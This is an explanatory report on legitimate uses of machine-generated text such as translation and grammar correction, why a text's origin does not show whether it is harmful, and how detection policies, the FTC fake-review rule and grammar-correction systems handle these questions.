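# Legitimate uses of machine-generated text, and how detection policies should treat them

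## What machine-generated text is, and how it came to be treated as suspect

Machine-generated text is writing in a human language that a computer program has produced, changed or added to. It comes from chatbots such as ChatGPT, but also from translation services, grammar checkers and tools that suggest how to finish a sentence in an email. Since about 2019, researchers and companies have built detectors, which are programs that use a text's wording to estimate whether a machine wrote it, or how much of it. Schools, journals, publishers and online platforms use them to enforce rules on machine-written text. Detectors grew out of research on fake news, but much of the text they now check is ordinary prose that a program has corrected or translated.

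This report uses the definition that Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022) give in *Machine Generated Text*, a survey of the dangers of such text and the methods for detecting it. They include any natural-language text that is "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", wording they deliberately kept broad to avoid excluding relevant research. The definition covers an invented news story, a letter translated by a program, and a paragraph in which a grammar checker moved one comma. Their list of generating tasks includes speech recognition, so a dictated email also counts. The definition excludes program code, though they expected the term to widen and noted that code-writing models could already complete programming assignments without setting off common plagiarism checkers.

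This broad definition does no harm in the survey, which concentrates on attackers who try to pass machine text off as human. A school rule that copied the definition without that focus on attackers would ban spellcheck. The same survey cites a figure that one in three internet users aged 16 to 64, more than a billion people, had used an online translation tool in the previous week. Two narrower terms help. In *assisted writing*, the content comes from a person, and a machine has corrected, translated or revised the wording. A *fully generated text* is one a machine wrote from a short instruction, with little content from a person.

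### How a language model writes

Behind most of these tools now stands a language model, a program that gives each possible next word or word-piece (a "token") a probability and writes by choosing among them. Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2020), in *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*, an early survey of detectors, set out the mathematics, which is short. The model treats the probability of a whole text as a product, one factor per token, each depending on everything before it:

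p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In training, the program reads very large amounts of existing text and adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. To write, it calculates the probability of each possible next token. After "The meeting is on" it might give "Monday" 20%, "Tuesday" 15%, "the" 8%, and tiny probabilities to thousands of other tokens. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

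A program that always picks the most likely next token tends to produce generic, repetitive prose, so most programs sample from the more likely tokens instead. One method samples from a fixed number of top tokens. Another samples from the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds a threshold, so the set is larger when many words would fit. Both methods can leave statistical traces, such as too many common words, and detectors look for these.

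A chatbot edits and composes by this same procedure, continuing from whatever words come before. If those words are only an instruction, the content has to come from patterns in the training text, but if they include someone's own paragraph and a request to fix the grammar, the most likely continuation is that paragraph with a few changes. Researchers who study writers at work distinguish editing from composing by what the writer asks for. In an experiment in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), participants could select a passage and request a revision, or put the cursor at a gap and have the model continue from there. They then accepted or rejected what the model proposed.

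If a person writes one paragraph and a program writes the next, a reader can in principle separate the human text from the machine text. That isn't possible when a program paraphrases a person's paragraph, because every sentence then expresses a human idea in machine wording. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) argue in *EditLens*, a paper on measuring machine editing, that labelling single words or sentences as human or machine makes no sense for paraphrased text like this.

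### One paragraph in four versions

Suppose a tenant whose first language is Spanish writes to a housing office. Here is the paragraph untouched:

> The heating in our flat don't work since two weeks. I called three times to the office and nobody came. My daughter have asthma and the doctor says the cold make it worse. Please send somebody before Friday.

A grammar tool might return this:

> The heating in our flat hasn't worked for two weeks. I have called the office three times and nobody has come. My daughter has asthma and the doctor says the cold makes it worse. Please send somebody before Friday.

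Or the tenant writes in Spanish and has a program translate:

> Our flat has had no heating for two weeks. I have phoned the office three times, but no one has come. My daughter has asthma, and her doctor says the cold makes it worse. Please send someone before Friday.

Or the tenant types only "write a complaint to my housing office about broken heating":

> I am writing to express my serious concern about the ongoing heating failure in my home. Despite repeated attempts to contact your office, the issue remains unresolved and is causing considerable distress to my family. I kindly request that you treat this matter as a priority.

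The broad definition puts the last three letters in one class. But the corrected and translated letters include every fact the tenant had to give, while the generated one leaves out the daughter, the doctor and Friday, and adds "repeated attempts" that were not in the instruction and may not have happened. Measuring machine involvement by counting words works poorly for the translation, because a program chose every English word in it but contributed almost none of the content.

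Machine editing can change a text's content as well as its wording. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human essay drafts with machine-edited versions and found that the edited essays used more analytical vocabulary and lost the first-person voice. In a separate user study, people who relied heavily on a model argued more from statistics and expert opinion, while people who wrote alone drew more on personal experience. A tool given more freedom to rewrite could well turn "my daughter has asthma" into a general remark about cold homes and respiratory health. The extent of the changes depends heavily on the request. In one example from Thai and colleagues, "Fix any mistakes" changed only spelling and grammar, while "Make it more descriptive" kept the writer's ideas but rewrote most of the sentences.

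### From fake news to coursework

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, then an unusually fluent language model, for nine months because it feared abuse. The delay achieved little, because within four months of GPT-2's first release Rowan Zellers and colleagues had released Grover, a model of the same size described in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). Grover could write a news article to match a given headline, author and date. Training it took two weeks and cost about $25,000, which Jawahar and colleagues noted even small organisations could afford.

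Zellers and colleagues built Grover to study the threat of machine-written fake news before it became widespread, so they also turned it into a detector. They gave the detector 5,000 articles that Grover had written and as much real news as it needed, and found that the best models for generating fake news were also the best at spotting it. But all the fake articles in the experiment were machine-written and all the genuine ones were human-written, so a program that learned to recognise machine wording looked as if it had learned to recognise deception. Outside the experiment, machine wording is not a reliable sign of deception, as Tal Schuster and colleagues soon showed in their own experiment.

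A year later, the framing was established. Jawahar and colleagues presented detectors as a defence against fake news, fake product reviews, spam and phishing, and cited studies in which people could identify machine-written examples no better than by guessing. They proposed that platforms use detectors to remove machine text automatically "when the intention of the TGM generated text is abuse" ("TGM" is their abbreviation for a text-generating model). But a detector can analyse only the text, not the intention behind it. Their survey lists story-writing, code completion and radiology reports among the good uses of the same models, and a detector of the kind it describes would flag those as readily as spam.

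These fears had a basis in real events. Crothers and colleagues describe a project that submitted GPT-2 text to a US federal website for public comments until half of all the comments came from the model. In another case, a model trained on a 4chan message board produced roughly a tenth of the board's posts in a day. Crothers and colleagues also list academic dishonesty as an abuse, in the same sentence as phishing and disinformation.

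After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, anyone with a web browser could generate text, which had previously taken hardware and some skill. Institutions reacted within months. In January 2023 Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, announced that the journal would not accept text from ChatGPT. In February the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions because it was receiving so many machine-written stories, and in April Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, added a detector for AI writing. Some people in education were already asking for finer distinctions. Rowland (2023), an adviser in student services at the University of Queensland, opened a guide for academics with a student asking whether ChatGPT was allowed for assignments, and the answer began, "It depends on what you want to use it for".

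### What people ask for

The largest body of evidence on that question comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI researchers and academic economists. They drew 1.58 million messages at random from over 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A language model sorted each message into one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no researcher read the messages. The team checked the model's sorting against human judgement on a public collection of chats.

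Writing accounted for 28.1% of all messages and about 40% of those related to work. In about two-thirds of the writing messages, by the paper's count, users asked ChatGPT to modify their own text instead of creating something new. David Deming, a Harvard economist who co-wrote the paper, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the overall picture was "more wholesome and practical than I expected".

The two-thirds figure is probably too high. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* breaks it down into editing and critique, translation, and "argument/summary generation". The last category doesn't fit with the others, because the sorting instructions OpenAI published define it as arguments or summaries on topics the user has *not* supplied in detail. One of the examples is a request for a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln, which is just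 what a teacher worries about. Without that category, editing and critique (10.6% of all messages) and translation (4.5%) come to about 54% of writing messages. That is still more than half, but some of those requests yield no edited text, since a critique may consist only of comments, and "How do you say Happy Birthday in Hindi?" counts as translation.

The 54% figure also may not apply to a classroom or an editorial office for other reasons. The sample excludes business and education accounts, people who were not logged in, and everyone under 18. It also counts messages rather than texts, and one person may send ten messages to polish a cover letter while another gets a whole essay with one. So even if the figure were reliable, it would not mean that 54% of the machine-generated or machine-edited texts a teacher receives began as the student's own writing.

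Newer data do not settle the split between editing and generating text. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than one billion ChatGPT users and still lists writing among the three leading uses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that creating written and visual material remained the main use at work on personal accounts in the first quarter of 2026, though its share was falling. The public figures in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) run to September 2026 but cover only broad topics, and they group editing and generating together under "writing".

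Smaller studies suggest the mix of uses shifts with the task. When participants in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) wrote short stories with a chatbot, 38% of their requests were for editing, 30% for complete drafts and only 3% for spelling or grammar. In a second, more tightly constrained task, editing requests were rare. Defenders of strict rules can also point to an estimate, cited in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), that 33% to 46% of workers on the online job market Mechanical Turk used a language model for a paid summarising task.

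### What counts as a detector's error

A detector typically returns a score, and whoever runs it chooses a threshold at or above which a text is flagged. In an invented example, a university tests a detector on 1,100 essays, already knowing how each was written.

| How the essay came about | Essays | Flagged | Not flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly human | 900 | 18 | 882 | False positive rate: 18 of 900, or 2% |
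| Fully generated | 100 | 80 | 20 | False negative rate: 20 of 100, or 20% |
| Human, then machine-corrected | 100 | 30 | 70 | Flag rate: 30 of 100, or 30% |

The false positive rate is the share of wholly human texts that the detector flags. The false negative rate is the share of machine-written texts that it fails to flag. The flag rate is the share of any group of texts that it flags. A university can observe only the last of the three on real coursework, because nobody knows the true origin of each text. Here the flag rate for the whole pile is 128 out of 1,100, or just under 12%.

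Raising the threshold produces fewer flags in every row, so the false positive rate falls and the false negative rate rises. No single threshold suits every use, and Jawahar and colleagues noted that an email filter and a social network would need different balances between the two errors.

The bottom row has a flag rate but no error rate because whether those 30 flags are errors depends on the university's rule. If the university forbids all machine involvement, the detector caught 30 essays and missed 70. If it allows proofreading, the detector flagged 30 students who did nothing wrong. Thai and colleagues, most of whom work for the detection company Pangram Labs, faced this choice when they tested Pangram's detector, which scores texts from 0 to 1. They set the threshold at 0.001 to separate wholly human writing from text with any machine involvement, and at 0.998 to pick out only fully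 generated text.

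## Deciding what to prevent: why a text's origin does not show whether it does harm

Anyone writing a policy on machine-generated text must first decide what harm it should prevent. "AI writing" is too vague a target, because people worry about it for different reasons, and each calls for a different check. A fake review deceives buyers about a customer's experience, so a platform needs to know whether the reviewer ever used the product. An editor worried about fabricated facts has to look them up, whether or not the writer meant to deceive anyone. Spam does harm through its volume, even if every sentence is accurate. Of these cases, authorship is the main thing to check only when a student hands in a chatbot's essay, because the student may get credit for a skill they lack.

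During disasters, emergency services read social media posts to learn who needs help and where. Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested detectors on such posts in *CrisisFake*. They observe that "provenance and veracity are related but distinct", where provenance means a text's origin and veracity its truth. Examples like theirs include both true and false posts, whether written by people or machines.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
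|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | A resident reports that a road is under water | A resident spreads a false rumour that a bridge has collapsed |
| A machine wrote or edited it | A flood victim uses a program to translate a call for help | Someone generates rescue requests from people who don't exist, and boats go to the wrong streets |

A filter that deleted the bottom row would remove the translated call for help and keep the false rumour. But Zhou and Zhan also call the two questions "related". If most machine-written posts in a stream are fake and most human-written ones are honest, a post's origin gives a moderator some evidence of whether it is honest.

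### True and false text from the same machine

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019; journal version 2020), Schuster, Shah and colleagues were the first to test by experiment the separation between a text's origin and its harm. Researchers had used stylometry, the analysis of writing style, to identify authors and to spot lies, since people's wording tends to change when they deceive. Schuster and colleagues suspected that a language model writes in the same style whether its user wants a true sentence or a false one.

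Their main experiment simulates two users of the same autocomplete tool. The responsible user accepts a suggestion only after checking that it is true, while the malicious user accepts only false ones. The team took CNN articles from an existing collection that pairs each article with questions about it. They added a question and the word "Answer:" to the end of the article, had Grover, the 2019 fake-news generator, continue from there, and kept the first sentence it produced. They discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest by hand, counting an answer as false if it contained at least one false statement. They also deleted the sentence most likely to contain the correct answer, which left little in the article to check against.

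For one article about a tax dispute in Argentina, the question was who had appealed for dialogue and respect. Grover generated the name of an opposition politician, with an official-sounding title, but the right answer was the president. The mistake can't be detected from the style of the sentence.

In a second experiment, the team altered *New York Times* articles by deleting "not" or "no" in some places and adding it in others. They used GPT-2 to find where the additions would read most naturally, and they kept the total number of negations the same. In an article about a politician's confirmation hearing, deleting a "not" changed the claim that she did not know the difference between two ways of measuring school performance into the claim that she did.

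Schuster and colleagues used the detector that came with Grover and tuned it for each task by training it on examples. They also ran it on tasks where it only had to tell human text from machine text.

| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy after tuning |
|---|---|
| Human articles and articles written wholly by GPT-2 | 94% |
| Human articles and human articles with a machine-written ending, even one sentence long | 95% |
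| Human answers and machine answers to questions about an article | 83% |
| True machine answers and false machine answers | 71% |
| Original articles and articles with two inverted statements | 53% |
| Original articles and articles with six or ten inverted statements | 65% |

The fairest comparison is between the two rows about answers, because the texts are of the same kind and length. The gap there is only 12 points, so the detector did learn something about falsehood. But its 71% accuracy overstates how much it learned. Always guessing the more common label would have scored 51%, and a simple program that looked only at length reached 56%, because a single false statement made a whole answer false and so longer answers were false more often. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

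The inverted articles are a slightly different test, because people wrote the true versions and all but a few words of the false ones. They show that a machine can help someone falsify an article while leaving nearly all of its human wording in place, so a detector that looks for machine style has almost no evidence to use.

Without tuning, the detector's score fell only from 94% to 90% on articles written wholly by GPT-2, but from 95% to 51% on articles where the machine had written the last fifth. So it needed samples from the attacker's tool to spot a machine-written ending on a human article, but could recognise a fully generated article without them.

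Schuster and colleagues then gave about 100 of the machine answers to two volunteers. The first had only the text, like the detector, and scored an F1 of 0.68, against the detector's 0.71. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge finds most of the fakes and raises few false alarms.) The second could consult outside sources and scored 0.84. With one person in each condition, some of that difference may be due to the individuals, but we would expect such a difference if the information needed to judge an answer mostly lies outside the text. Readers given the articles with two inversions recognised 91% of the originals but only 59% of the altered ones, even with the negations highlighted. In 40% of those misses, though, the added negation had not changed the meaning.

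### Tests since 2019

GPT-2 and Grover are old models, and chatbots write far better. But the same problem has appeared in later tests, including tests of detectors meant to judge truth directly.

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained a range of fake-news detectors on real news by people, fake news by people and fake news by ChatGPT. The detectors identified nearly all of ChatGPT's fake articles but far fewer of those written by people. To test true text in ChatGPT's wording, the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase real news articles and checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning. In a collection of celebrity news, one detector correctly classified 81% of the original true articles as real, but only 24% of the true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased.

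All the machine text in the detector's training data was fake, so it had learned to treat machine wording as a sign of fakery. When Su and colleagues added true machine paraphrases to the training data, the share of such paraphrases it accepted rose to 91%, and the share of human-written fakes it caught rose from 78% to 84%. I read this as removing a bias against machine wording, which is a smaller achievement than learning to recognise truth.

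A detector can also learn to treat machine wording as a sign that news is real. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a detector trained only on machine-written real news and human-written fake news. It did well on those two kinds of article and worse on human-written real news and machine-written fake news, apparently because it was sorting by origin. Whether a detector counts machine wording for or against a text depends on its training data.

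Readers seem to treat a text's origin and its truth as separate questions. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants judged both for news texts, some of them written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They were better at judging whether machine-written texts were true, which is the more important question, than whether a machine had written them. For truthful machine-written texts, they judged origin correctly 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and truth correctly 65.8% of the time. For machine-written fakes, the figures were 58.6% and 75.1%.

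The best evidence against Schuster and colleagues comes from *Beyond Belief* (2026), which compared neutral text and misinformation from the same model on the same topic. Phrases such as "many residents", "some experts" and "in recent months" appeared 0.90 to 1.68 times per paragraph in the misinformation and never in the neutral text. So a model's style can change when it produces falsehoods, at least for the two fairly small models tested.

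The difference probably comes from the instructions. *Beyond Belief* asked the model for misinformation, and a program inventing an event has no real witness or date to supply. In the 2019 experiment, the model received the same kind of request every time, and a person then picked out the false answers. A careful liar could also ask the model for invented names and dates. Vague sourcing is a fault in human writing too, so looking for it helps an editor judge the evidence whoever wrote the text.

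Even in human writing, style is not a reliable sign of falsehood. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Potthast and colleagues in which style distinguished highly partisan news from mainstream news fairly well (F1 of 0.78) but identified fake news poorly (0.46).

None of these experiments used the strongest models of 2026. Newer models may leave different traces, but responsible and malicious users can both switch to the same newer model, and their texts will then share a style again.

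### Looking for the harm itself

Some researchers who build and test detectors have drawn the same conclusion. For *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) assembled more than six million machine-written texts to compare 12 detectors. They conclude that machine authorship was for a long time a useful stand-in for harm but no longer is, because so much generated text is now legitimate. They think finding misinformation, hate speech and abuse should come first. They still see some use in knowing a text's origin, because an editor who knows that a machine wrote a text knows what kinds of error to expect and that its facts may be out of date.

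A text is easiest to judge without knowing its origin when someone can test its content. Companies now receive many reports of security flaws in their software that were written by language models, and some describe flaws that don't exist. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) argues that for such reports "the variable that matters is not provenance but correctness". Whether a report is useful depends on whether engineers can reproduce the flaw, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it.

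*CrisisFake* shows the risk of replacing such checks with a detector. Half of its 12,000 posts were written by a model instructed to use only facts taken from real posts. With a threshold meant to produce few false positives, the best of 14 off-the-shelf detector configurations caught only 3.6% of the machine-written posts. A perfect detector would hardly have been better for the rescuers, since it would have discarded 6,000 posts written to carry real information. Zhou and Zhan recommend checking claims against other evidence and holding sources accountable.

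*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for journalists, added to a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. The tool compares a text with claims that fact-checkers have already debunked, looks up the website's reputation, and marks persuasion techniques and subjective sentences. It also estimates whether a machine wrote the text, and presents this as one signal among several.

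Milner and colleagues say that machine translation and grammar correction are legitimate and that their detector therefore focuses on malicious machine text. The distinction is right, but the detector probably cannot make it. It sorts sentences into four categories, from "highly likely human" to "highly likely machine generated", and none of them indicates whether the text is malicious. A journalist who sees a high score still has to work out whether the page is propaganda or a translated press release, which the other signals are meant to help with.

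### When origin does matter

One good reply from defenders of stricter rules is that language models make deception less work. A person who wants to post 500 fake reviews no longer has to write them. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed its rule on fake reviews, it warned that AI can write reviews "nearly indistinguishable from reviews written by people", as the law firm Mintz (2024) reports. Su and colleagues cite an estimate that between January 2022 and April 2023 the production of machine-written articles grew by 342% on misinformation sites, against 79.4% on mainstream news sites. These growth rates suggest that people who publish misinformation took up the tools faster, though they don't show what share of machine-written articles was false.

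If machine-written items are more often bad, origin is evidence, and how far to rely on it depends on the numbers. Suppose a company receives 1,000 security reports, half written by people and half by language models, and 10% of the human reports and 60% of the machine ones are worthless. (These figures are invented.) Knowing that a report is machine-written raises the chance that it is worthless from 35% to 60%, which is useful when staff can't check everything at once. But a company that threw away every machine-written report would lose 200 good ones, almost a third of all the good reports. It would do better to put the machine-written reports later in the queue, or to ask their senders for a working demonstration.

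This example assumes that the company knows the origin of every report, which a detector can only estimate. It also assumes that honest reporters use language models much less than careless ones do. As more honest reporters use language models to write up real findings, the two failure rates move closer together and the company learns less from a report's origin.

*Interrupting the Chain* raises the possibility that someone could publish truthful machine-written text to build up an account's credibility, then use the account for fabrications later. Checking each text for truth would miss this until the fabrications began. To catch it sooner, a platform would have to look at how accounts behave over time, and a sudden mass of machine-written posts could be a useful clue.

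The other reply is that some texts matter mainly as evidence about a person. If a chatbot wrote a student's essay on the causes of the First World War, an examiner learns nothing about the student from it, even if it is accurate and well argued. Similarly, readers of a personal testimony want to know what the witness saw and felt, and they can't learn that from an account a program made up from a one-line instruction, even if it happens to be correct. In these cases the harm is a false claim about who did the work, so the four-cell table no longer applies in the same way.

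Peer review is another example, because a journal or conference asks for the judgement of an expert who has read the paper. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) warns that reviewers may rely on generated reviews without reading the paper thoroughly, and cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, were AI-assisted. "AI-assisted" could cover both a reviewer who spent a day on the paper and then had a program correct the English, and one who pasted the paper into a chatbot and signed the result, but only the second failed to do what the conference asked.

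Even where authorship matters, a policy has to say which part of the work must be the person's own. In a history exam that may be the argument, which is still the student's own if software corrects the grammar. In a language exam the grammar must be the student's own, because the examiner is marking it. A witness's translated statement is still testimony, provided the translation is faithful.

Even when a text's origin matters, a detector may not be the right way to establish authorship. Dugan and colleagues oppose using detectors in any disciplinary or punitive setting, because of the damage a false accusation does. Origin matters most in exams, where a flag is also most likely to lead to punishment. A school can often get better evidence by watching students write or asking them to explain what they wrote.

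### Rules that name the act

Two large rule-makers already have rules that target the harmful act. One is Google, whose search engine has to deal with sites that publish thousands of pages to attract visitors. Its spam policy used to name the method, "automatically-generated content". In March 2024 Google replaced this with a policy on "scaled content abuse". Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that the company wanted to be able to act whether automation, people or both had produced the pages.

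The version in force in November 2026 defines the abuse as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created". The first example in Google's list is using generative AI to make many pages that add no value. Another is copying other sites' material and running it through automatic translation or synonym-swapping, when the result has little value to users. The policy doesn't forbid either tool in itself, and separate guidance from Google calls generative AI "particularly useful" for researching a topic and adding structure to original content. The policy's weakness is that "value" and "purpose" are matters of judgement, so someone who runs a site with 5,000 machine-translated product pages may find it hard to predict whether the site breaks the policy.

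The FTC's rule relies more on facts that someone can check. It took effect on 21 October 2024, and the FTC attached the text as of 17 December 2025 to FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a model letter to companies it suspected of breaking the rule. Under section 465.2, a business may not write, create or sell a review that materially misrepresents any of the following:

- that the reviewer exists
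- that the reviewer used or otherwise had experience with the product or service
- what that experience was

The section doesn't mention AI. A hotel owner who writes five reviews by hand in the names of invented guests breaks it, but a real guest can dictate a complaint in Portuguese and post a machine translation without breaking it. In answers to businesses' questions, FTC staff apply the same test to AI-generated presenters in advertisements. The rule forbids them only if the underlying testimonial is fake or false, though other law on deception may still apply. A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

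The rule does not make ordinary consumers liable for what they write, so it does not cover a customer who asks a chatbot to embellish a review of a real stay. It prohibits misstatements of experience but not of opinion, so it does not stop a reviewer from falsely claiming to like a product. It also does not require websites that merely host reviews to investigate them.

Enforcing it doesn't require determining whether a machine wrote the text. FTC staff give examples of warning signs for a business that pays a third party to generate reviews: the reviews appear too soon after purchase to reflect real use, a large number arrive in a short time, or they describe the wrong product. Either people or a machine could produce reviews with any of these signs.

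Whether a tool's maker should answer for its use is a harder question, and the FTC has changed its mind about it. Rytr sold an AI writing service that included a review generator. According to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, users chose a tone, some keywords and the number of reviews they wanted, and the service produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews. The FTC finalized a settlement order against Rytr in December 2024, according to Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum*. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) reports that on 22 December 2025 the FTC announced both that it had set the order aside and that it had issued ten warning letters to companies over possible fake reviews.

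Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the dismissal as a move away from targeting technology that people could misuse and towards targeting the misuse itself. The FTC's stated reasons were that the order did not meet the requirements of the FTC Act and that it burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's policy. A supporter of the original order could answer that a program that invents details of a stay or a purchase has few honest uses, unlike a grammar checker or a translator, and that stopping one supplier is easier than pursuing thousands of buyers.

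## Grammar correction: how it works and where it becomes rewriting

Grammar correction is probably the easiest kind of machine help to defend, because the writer supplies the content and the program repairs the wording. But a policy that permits it needs a clear limit, since a chatbot that fixes one verb can also rewrite the paragraph around it. Researchers who build these tools define the job broadly. The survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant and Qorib, 2022) counts misspellings and badly chosen words as errors, alongside missing prepositions and verbs that don't agree with their subjects. Word choice is a difficult category for a policy, because a program that replaces wrong words can easily replace words that are merely plain.

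### From hand-written rules to chatbots

The tenant's letter to the housing office began, "The heating in our flat don't work since two weeks." The verb form, preposition and tense are wrong, and the errors are connected, because English uses "hasn't worked" with "for two weeks". The corrections below are invented examples of how each method treats that sentence.

The oldest checkers apply rules that people wrote by hand. One rule might flag "don't" whenever the noun just before it is singular. Here the checker correctly proposes "doesn't", but only by luck, because that noun is "flat", which isn't the subject. In "The radiators in our flat don't work", the same rule would flag a correct verb. *A Systematic Review of Automated Grammar Checking in English Language* (2018) notes that rules are easy to add but hard to manage in large numbers, and lists one checker whose overflagging was still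 43.5% after its makers reduced it.

Statistical classifiers replaced many of the rules with probabilities. *A Simple but Effective Classification Model for Grammatical Error Correction* (2018) describes a separate classifier for each of five error types. The verb agreement classifier learned to predict a verb's form from the surrounding words, using Wikipedia and a large collection of American English as training data. It changes a verb only if it assigns another form a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. In the tenant's sentence, it might assign "doesn't" a probability of 0.97 and make that change, leaving "since" to a different classifier.

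A tagging model labels every word with an edit:

| The heating in our flat | don't | work | since | two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | replace with "doesn't" | keep | replace with "for" | keep |

The result, "The heating in our flat doesn't work for two weeks", is still wrong, because changing the preposition means changing the tense too. A second pass might catch that. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that taggers struggle with connected errors like these. A tagger can only make edits from a fixed list, which limits what it can fix but also stops it from rewriting freely.

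Other systems treat correction as translation from faulty English into correct English. *Exploiting N-Best Hypotheses to Improve an SMT Approach to Grammatical Error Correction* (2016) describes a system that learned from two collections of learners' sentences paired with corrections, and used a separate model of the corrected text to favour natural wording. Later systems use neural networks and produce the new sentence word by word. Such a system can fix all three faults together and return "The heating in our flat hasn't worked for two weeks."

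Researchers disagree about how cautious the translation-style systems are. Labib and colleagues say they tend to change too much, while Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, say they are biased towards copying the original. Karpo and Chernodub compare them with chatbots, which may explain the difference.

A general language model can correct grammar without special training if it is given an instruction such as "Correct the grammar". It might return the same sentence as the translation-style system, or "Our heating has been out of order for the past two weeks." Both sentences are true and in good English, but the second replaces words that weren't wrong. There is no separate step to check whether a word is wrong before the model changes it.

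### How researchers score a correction

Researchers distinguish minimal correction, which fixes only errors, from fluency correction, which also makes the text sound natural. *The MultiGEC-2025 Shared Task on Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction at NLP4CALL* (Masciolini, Caines and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two with a learner's get-well message. The minimal version keeps "I am sorry to hear about you", which is odd but grammatical. The fluency version changes this to "I was sorry to hear about your illness", which reads better but names an illness that the learner had only implied.

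To score a minimal correction, software compares the system's edits with those of a human expert. Precision is the share of the system's edits that match the expert's. Recall is the share of the expert's edits that the system made. The usual score, F0.5, combines them and gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

Suppose an essay needs 16 corrections, and a program proposes 10, of which 8 are right. Precision is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 and recall is 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5, so F0.5 is (1.25 × 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.71. A program with precision 0.5 and recall 0.8 would find more of the errors but score only 0.54, because half of its changes would be wrong.

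A missed error leaves the text as the writer wrote it, but a wrong correction damages something that was right. Masciolini and colleagues have language learners in mind, who use the tool because they are unsure and so are poorly placed to reject a bad suggestion. Policy writers have another reason to care about precision, because unnecessary edits turn a correction into a rewrite.

The score has a weakness, because a sentence often has several good corrections and the expert wrote down only one. Labib and colleagues examined 1,730 cases in which their best system, GPT-4o with extra training on corrected essays, differed from the expert. Two language models compared the two edits in each case, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed. The system's edit was rated better in 36% of cases, the expert's in 26%, and the two were rated equally good in the rest. So a precision of 80%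 doesn't mean that a fifth of the edits are mistakes. But these ratings measure which correction was better, and an edit can improve a sentence that had no error.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

MultiGEC-2025 was a competition covering twelve European languages. The same team won the minimal-correction contest in every language, with a version of Google's open Gemma 2 model that it had trained further on corrected texts. Its scores, out of 100, were:

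| Language | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 80.8 | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| Ukrainian | 74.3 | 54.1 | 69.2 |
| German | 68.2 | 66.4 | 67.8 |
| Italian | 69.0 | 59.5 | 66.9 |
| Czech | 65.2 | 52.1 | 61.9 |
| English | 62.2 | 50.8 | 59.6 |
| Swedish | 54.5 | 45.9 | 52.6 |
| Russian | 61.1 | 33.0 | 52.2 |
| Estonian | 56.6 | 38.8 | 51.8 |
| Greek | 53.8 | 45.1 | 51.8 |
| Slovene | 53.9 | 30.4 | 46.7 |
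| Icelandic | 48.0 | 6.5 | 21.1 |

The ranking of languages is less meaningful because the texts differ. Some come from beginners and others from native speakers, and the Icelandic set includes master's theses. The Icelandic experts also made fluency edits, so a system that fixed only errors would miss many of their changes. The competition's rules prohibited putting the data into commercial chatbots, so the table doesn't show how well those would perform.

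Commercial models have since done well in English. Karpo and Chernodub tested six of them on a standard collection of 4,477 sentences, mostly from learners' essays. The best earlier score for a single model, as opposed to several models combined, was 78.70, by another specially trained Gemma 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78.32 with no extra training. (The texts differ from the competition's, so these scores and the 59.6 in the table aren't comparable.)

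That result required detailed prompting. When asked only to fix all grammar and spelling errors, Gemini had an F0.5 of about 56 and a precision of about 53, so nearly half of its edits did not match the expert's. The successful instructions listed what to fix and what to leave alone, and gave five examples, one of which needed no change. The researchers also submitted 15 sentences at a time because they had found that models edit less when they receive many sentences together. Few people who paste an email into a chatbot will do any of this. Karpo and Chernodub ran each set-up only once, and the models may have been trained on some of the public test material.

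### When the grammar fix changes more than grammar

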